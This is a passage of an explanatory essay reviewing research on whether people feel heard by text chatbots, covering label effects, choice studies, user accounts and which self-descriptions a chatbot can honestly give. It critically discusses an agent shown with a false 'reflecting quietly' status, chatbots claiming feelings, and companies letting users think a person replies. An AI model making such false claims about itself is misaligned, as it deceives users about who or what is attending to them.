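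The comparison with counsellors is limited because a silent counsellor is still watching and listening, while Jiang's agent isn't attending to anything when it holds back a finished reply. The status label is harder to defend than the pause. Users can interpret an unlabelled pause for themselves, but "Assistant is reflecting quietly" is untrue if the agent has finished reflecting. "Take a moment before you read on" would give the user the same time without the false claim.

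Real reasoning time avoids part of this problem because the wait reflects actual processing. Many current models generate intermediate text to work through a question before they answer, and an app can display a summary or a "thinking" label in the meantime. But the wait doesn't show that the processing was good or had much to do with the user's feelings. A model might spend 20 seconds checking the rules on bereavement leave without considering why the woman is asking. A busy server can also lengthen the wait without any extra processing.

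Jiang and colleagues propose that the model use this pause to work out the user's emotional state before it replies. A label like "reflecting" would then be more accurate, but the length of the pause would depend on how long the computation takes rather than on what is tactful. For example, "My dad died last night" is easy to process, but a friend would still not answer it instantly.

They also suggest a slider that would let users set the pace, from "Efficient" to "Reflective". Someone who chooses slower replies knows where the pauses come from, so nobody is deceiving them. It is unclear whether the pauses would still feel like attention, because neither Jiang's experiment nor Tan's compared people who knew the delay was artificial with people who didn't.

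## Do people feel heard by a text agent they know is a machine?

A friend who replies by text can't nod or murmur either, so some of a chatbot's limits come from text rather than from being a machine. But people may feel differently about a reply because they know no person read their message. Researchers can separate these effects by giving people written replies and changing only whether they say a person or a machine wrote them.

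### The writer and the label

In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) asked participants to record themselves describing a complex situation they were dealing with. Some then received a written reply from another participant, and the rest received one of similar length from Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot at the time. The researchers told them that either a person or Bing Chat had written the reply, regardless of which was true.

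Participants rated how far the reply made them feel understood, validated, affirmed, seen, accepted and cared for, and the average of these six ratings was their score for feeling heard. The figures below come from *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, a Korean statistics course that uses the published data on 455 people. On a seven-point scale, replies written by the AI averaged 5.74 and replies written by people averaged 5.17. Replies labelled as AI averaged 5.13, and those labelled as human averaged 5.81.

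| Rating | Change when the AI wrote the reply | Change when the label said AI |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling heard | +0.57 | −0.68 |
| Accuracy of the reply | +0.69 | −0.32 |
| Being understood by the responder | +0.72 | −0.70 |
| Connection to the responder | +0.64 | −0.93 |

Labelling replies as AI-written lowered the scores of AI and human replies by about the same amount (*p* = 0.94 for a difference). By subtraction, a correctly labelled AI reply would score about 5.4 out of 7, roughly 0.1 points below a correctly labelled human reply. Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) describe the two as equivalent in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*. On average, then, people felt fairly well heard by something they knew was a machine.

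The AI label lowered ratings of accuracy the least and ratings of connection the most. By the same subtraction, if both were correctly labelled, an AI reply would score nearly 0.4 points higher than a human one on accuracy and about 0.3 points lower on connection. People could apparently accept that a machine had understood their situation correctly without feeling close to it.

Other online participants wrote those human replies, but *Empathy on Demand* (2026) also tested experts' replies, in this case about verbal harassment. Participants felt more heard after replies from language models (5.43) than after replies from human experts (4.15) or non-experts (4.39).

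Bing Chat did this well with very formulaic writing. The course prints five of its replies in full, and every one opens with some version of "that sounds like a very difficult situation". Someone who couldn't decide whether to repair or replace a truck read that the situation was "very stressful" and that feeling torn was understandable. Each participant read only one reply, so none could notice the repeated opening.

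### What the label takes away

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 people. An AI wrote all the replies, and only the label varied between human and AI. People who thought a person had replied found the reply more empathic and supportive, and felt more positive emotions and fewer negative ones. The pattern held across different reply lengths, delays and AI models.

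Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the study's basic procedure for a class. Participants described a recent emotional experience, then waited 60 seconds while reading on screen that either an AI or another participant was writing a response. Every reply came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Among the 272 people in the analysis, being told that a person wrote the reply raised perceived empathy by 0.47 standard deviations, compared with 0.34 in the original study.

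The size of the penalty depends on what the reply offers. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, Rubin and colleagues prompted the AI to emphasise one of three things: understanding the person's feelings, sharing them, or caring about the person's well-being. Replies that emphasised understanding got almost the same ratings whether they were labelled as written by a person or by an AI. The other two kinds seemed more empathic when people thought a person had written them. Zhao found a similar pattern, although her participants rated different aspects of the same reply. The label had a small, non-significant effect on perceived understanding (*p* = 0.078) and a larger effect on perceived shared feeling and care.

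This matters for a text agent because it can show understanding through paraphrases, relevant questions and correct inferences. If the pattern holds more widely, people discount those signs only a little when they come from a machine.

Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, found hardly any penalty for labelling advice as AI-written. In their first experiment, 641 participants (after exclusions) rated advice for a friend whose relationship might be ending. The AI's advice averaged 4.02 out of 5 for quality and the human advice 3.58. An AI label lowered these scores by 0.1 to 0.2 points compared with a human label, and the difference didn't meet the researchers' strict threshold for significance.

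The raters were judging advice to somebody else, though, so they had less reason to care who had been listening. The study also used the texts that sounded most human and excluded 288 people who couldn't correctly recall their instructions. It is better evidence of how people judge writing than of how they feel when a reply addresses their own troubles.

### Choosing a person and preferring the machine's reply

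When people can choose between a reply from a person and one from an AI, they tend to choose the person. In four studies reported in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let participants choose a human or an AI to reply to each situation, then gave them a genuine reply from that source.

In the first three studies, participants imagined themselves in situations that the researchers had written. In one situation, you are on your way to tell your father how much you care about him, and arrive to find that he has died in his sleep. In the fourth study, participants described six situations from their own lives. The researchers obtained replies to up to two of these, which they sent to the participants within about a day.

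| Study | Who wrote the human replies | Humans chosen | How much higher AI replies scored (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: imagined situations | Five research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 for overall quality |
| 2: imagined situations | Research assistants | 57.8% | 0.84 for feeling heard |
| 3: imagined situations, good and bad | Online participants chosen for quality, and trained crisis responders | 62.1% | 0.21 for feeling heard |
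| 4: participants' own situations | Online participants | 58.4% | 0.26 for feeling heard |

Wenger and colleagues call this the AI empathy choice paradox. The preference for humans was consistent but modest, and about a quarter of the people in the first and fourth studies chose AI most of the time. The AI's lead was much smaller against good human writers and in the study where people read about their own lives.

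The ratings are weaker because participants rated only replies from the source they had chosen, so in the fourth study most of them compared replies to different problems. If they saved the problems that mattered most for a human reader, a stranger's reply to those might have disappointed them more easily. The ratings also didn't fully measure feeling heard, because the questions covered whether people felt comforted, cared for and validated, but not whether anyone had paid attention or understood.

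People can want a human reply and still rate it lower, since they may care about who reads their story as well as what comes back. According to the Harvard account, when Rubin and colleagues offered an instant AI reply or a later human one, many people chose to wait because they expected a human to understand them better, share their feelings and care more. Nautilus reports that in one of these experiments, 40% were willing to wait up to two years. Some may not have expected to wait that long, but their answer suggests a strong preference.

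Some people were willing to wait just to have a human read their account, even though the reader would not reply. They would get no nod, paraphrase or question to show that the reader was listening, so they wanted the attention itself.

### When the machine can answer back

Experiments with a single reply can show that a machine writes well about someone's trouble, but not much about how well it listens, because the speaker never gets to respond. In a conversation, the agent might ignore a correction, forget a detail or open every message the same way. It might also ask a question that the speaker is glad to answer.

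*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that used live text chats. People first said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or with another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them a partner, told them which kind it was, and had them chat for five minutes. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. Human and AI partners had the same instructions to be supportive and empathetic. The main analysis covered 944 people who had shared an experience.

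About two-thirds of participants chose the AI, the reverse of what Wenger and colleagues found. Shi and colleagues suggest that the prospect of a live conversation makes people think more about being judged. Before the chat, participants expected a human to be more supportive than an AI but also more judgmental. Those who then talked to a human found their partner less judgmental than they had expected.

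The AI had a clear advantage only among people who had asked for it. In that group, those who got the AI rated its empathy 0.72 points higher than those who got a human rated their partner's. Among people who had asked for a human, the AI did not seem significantly more empathic than the human partners, although those who got the AI were more satisfied with the conversation. A language model scored the AI's messages as equally empathic whether or not the user had chosen an AI, so the difference apparently lay in how people received them.

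People initially chose between a human and an AI themselves, so those who chose the AI may have differed in other ways, such as being more used to chatbots. The study also measured empathy, not whether people felt heard. Still, some people changed their minds after five minutes. Those who had asked for a human but got the AI rated its emotional support about as highly as people who had chosen the AI had expected to. Those who had asked for a human and got one found less support than they had expected.

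What a chatbot writes also matters when people know it is a machine. *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments by Telari, Gabbiadini and Riva on perceived responsiveness, the feeling that a partner understands, validates and cares about you. In the first, 163 people in Italy chatted for eight minutes with a chatbot that was instructed to be warm and empathetic, instructed to be factual and unemotional, or left on its default settings. People felt closer to the warm version and were more satisfied with the conversation. The default version did about as well as the factual one.

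In the second experiment, with 158 people, the chatbot asked either small-talk questions or more personal ones. The personal questions made people feel closer to it only indirectly. People who disclosed more tended to find the chatbot more responsive, and those who found it more responsive tended to feel closer to it. As in the Alexa study by Cho and colleagues, this chain is partly correlational, because the researchers controlled the questions and the style but not how responsive the chatbot seemed. The two experiments show that a chatbot people know is a machine can seem more or less responsive, but neither included a human partner, so they don't show how it compares with a person.

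Ovsyannikova and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people talked about their emotions for 25 minutes. The participants benefited emotionally, psychologically and in how they felt about their partner, whether they believed it was an AI or a human.

### What users say about being listened to

People who use chatbots for support in their own lives give the fullest descriptions of feeling heard. For *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected written accounts in 2024 from 270 ChatGPT users in 29 countries. One woman said she felt listened to and compared ChatGPT to a close friend, "a good listener and companion". A 47-year-old man wrote that he felt cared for and listened to "even though I wasn't talking to a human".

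A 20-year-old man told ChatGPT about losing his father. He said it responded more like a human "who genuinely cared about the loss of my father", which led him to open up more because he didn't feel like a burden. He also said it felt as though no real human was behind the messages. He seems to have felt cared for while knowing that nobody was there.

Others couldn't do this. One woman found ChatGPT's answers helpful and supportive, but felt that it wasn't a real person and "couldn't understand how I really feel". Another said she "felt like a loser" for talking to something that wasn't sentient. Better writing from the chatbot wouldn't resolve either complaint.

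Many complaints were about the writing, though. People called the replies generic, repetitive or cold, and some were hurt when ChatGPT told them to see a professional and offered little else. Luo and colleagues think users took these safety messages for coldness. Better replies could fix much of this, though they could not have satisfied the woman who wanted a real person.

Almost everyone in the survey found ChatGPT at least a little helpful, and 37% found it very helpful. But the researchers recruited only people who had used it for support more than once or twice, which excluded anyone who tried it once and gave up. Luo and colleagues also describe an interview study of 19 users who spoke of an "emotional sanctuary" and the "joy of connection". Neither study can show how common such feelings are among people who try a chatbot for support.

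### Does a machine's attention count?

One objection is that people do feel heard by a chatbot but are mistaken. The psychologist Anat Perry, who worked on the studies with Rubin, argues that human empathy has value partly because it takes effort. In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), Wenger explains that, in Perry's view, someone who makes an emotional effort for you is signalling that you are important to them. A chatbot makes no such effort and can answer a million other people while it answers the woman whose father died, so its reply doesn't mean that it chose her over anything else.

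A friend also has a stake in her, because saying the wrong thing may damage the friendship and the friend may need comforting herself one day. Desmond Ong, another of Rubin's co-authors, makes this point in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, saying that empathy between people builds a relationship, so someone who needs help later knows whom to turn to. The article also mentions the psychologist Molly Crockett's distinction between "thin" empathy, which chatbots provide, and "thick" empathy.

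The objection seems right about care but much weaker about understanding. When a friend gives up an evening to listen, that is evidence that she cares, but poor evidence that she has followed the story, because she could be thinking about work. A reply that depends on the details of what the woman wrote is better evidence of understanding, even if it took two seconds to produce.

This would also explain why the AI label did little harm to replies that showed understanding but more to replies that expressed shared feeling or concern. People may be sensibly discounting a machine's concern while crediting it with understanding. But some of the penalty looks like prejudice. In the experiment by Yin and colleagues, the label also lowered accuracy ratings by about 0.3 points, even though it had no bearing on whether the reply was accurate.

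Wenger and colleagues have a different answer to Perry's argument about effort. Their participants thought the AI had put more effort into its replies than the human writers had. The researchers aren't sure what this means, since participants may have answered as if a person had written the AI's replies. Either way, the finding shows only that a reply can look as though it took effort, while Perry's argument is about whether someone actually made the effort.

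Human listeners aren't always sincere or making an effort either, and speakers in the studies by Collins and colleagues mostly failed to notice when a listener was only pretending. Someone who waits for a human reader may get a bored one. Still, people may reasonably prefer a listener who might care to one that certainly doesn't.

Defenders of chatbots also point to their benefits. In the Penn State interview, Cameron argues for taking people at their word when they say they value a machine's empathy, and Wenger thinks it may be most valuable when no human is available. Someone who writes to a chatbot at three in the morning may have no friend to talk to. Researchers can measure whether that person feels calmer afterwards without settling what happens inside the machine.

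*Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, a philosophical reply to Perry, argues that the value of empathy doesn't depend only on the recipient's attitude. A parent's empathy is good for a child whether or not the child believes it is genuine. This undermines the idea that a chatbot's empathy is worthless just because people value it less once they know its source. But if a child can receive real empathy without recognising it, a user can presumably also feel empathy from a chatbot that has none.

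The benefits may also come with drawbacks that a five-minute experiment won't detect. Shi and colleagues worked with OpenAI on a 28-day study of 981 people who talked to ChatGPT every day. Participants' preferences shifted from talking to humans towards talking to AI, but only when the conversations turned personal. Ong worries that people who always take their problems to an AI may not develop the skills to handle them alone. Someone who finds an AI an adequate listener could therefore end up with fewer people who would listen well, though the shift in stated preferences doesn't show that anyone lost friends.

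Psychologists on both sides agree on much of the evidence. Perry and one of Wenger's co-authors helped write *AI-Generated Empathy* (Ong, Goldenberg, Inzlicht and Perry, 2026), a review that accepts both the high ratings for AI's replies and the preference for people. The remaining dispute is mostly about how much feeling heard is worth if nobody is concerned for the person.

### What a chatbot can honestly say

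Some of a chatbot's claims about its own attention are much more defensible than others. Suppose it is talking to the woman whose father died.

| What the chatbot might say | What would make it true | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| "I read all of this." | The model processed the whole message | Yes, unless the app cut some of it off |
| "You said your brother never rang you." | She wrote that | Yes, and she can check |
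| "I can see why you feel guilty about Tuesday." | The model has connected her guilt with the missed visit | Reasonable, if the rest of the reply makes the connection |
| "I've been thinking about you since Friday." | The model did something about her between messages | No, for an ordinary chatbot |
| "I'm always here for you." | The service stays available and is committed to her | Only partly, since a company can change or close it |
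| "I feel for you." | The model has feelings about her loss | Doubtful, and she can't check |

"I read all of this" is true but only acknowledges the message, while the sentence about the brother shows some of what the chatbot took from it. Honest and convincing wording overlap quite a lot, because a chatbot that sticks to what it can show will tend to say specific things about the user's message.

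Wenger and colleagues state without qualification that AI has no emotional experience. Even someone less certain of that would have no good reason to believe a chatbot that says "I feel for you", since a model trained on human writing would produce the phrase whether or not it felt anything. "I'm sorry about your father" is a borderline case, because people say it out of politeness as well as grief, and few users would take it as a claim about what the machine feels.

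Removing every expression of sympathy would probably be a mistake. People felt less close to Telari and colleagues' more restrained, factual chatbot than to their warm one. But the two differed in their whole style, so the experiment doesn't show that a chatbot has to claim feelings to get the benefit. It could show warmth by focusing on the user's situation, for example by writing, "You had one week to lose him and write a speech about him." A useful experiment would compare equally warm replies with and without claims about the chatbot's own emotions, and tell all participants that the replies came from a machine.

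In the experiment by Yin and colleagues, people felt more heard by 0.68 points when a reply was labeled as human. This makes it commercially harder for a company to be honest about who is replying, since it could make users feel more heard by letting them think it was a person. Doing so would deceive users, some of whom were willing to wait for a human reply.

The problem also arises when a person sends a message that an AI has drafted. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024), people found advice less empathic if they thought a human had written it with AI, by about the same amount as if they thought AI had written it alone. *Adolescent and Young Adult Preferences for the Delivery of Caring Contacts* (2026) reports that most of the young people interviewed disliked the idea of AI-generated messages of support, even if their care team approved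 each one. One said "it hurt a little bit" that a teacher had used AI to write their school recommendation.

Human listeners can seem less empathic if people suspect them of using AI, even when they don't. Participants in the studies by Rubin and colleagues found a supposedly human reply less empathic if they suspected, without any prompting, that an AI had helped to write it. Some people already wondered whether the Childhelp counsellors were bots, and chatbots that pass for people give others more reason to wonder.
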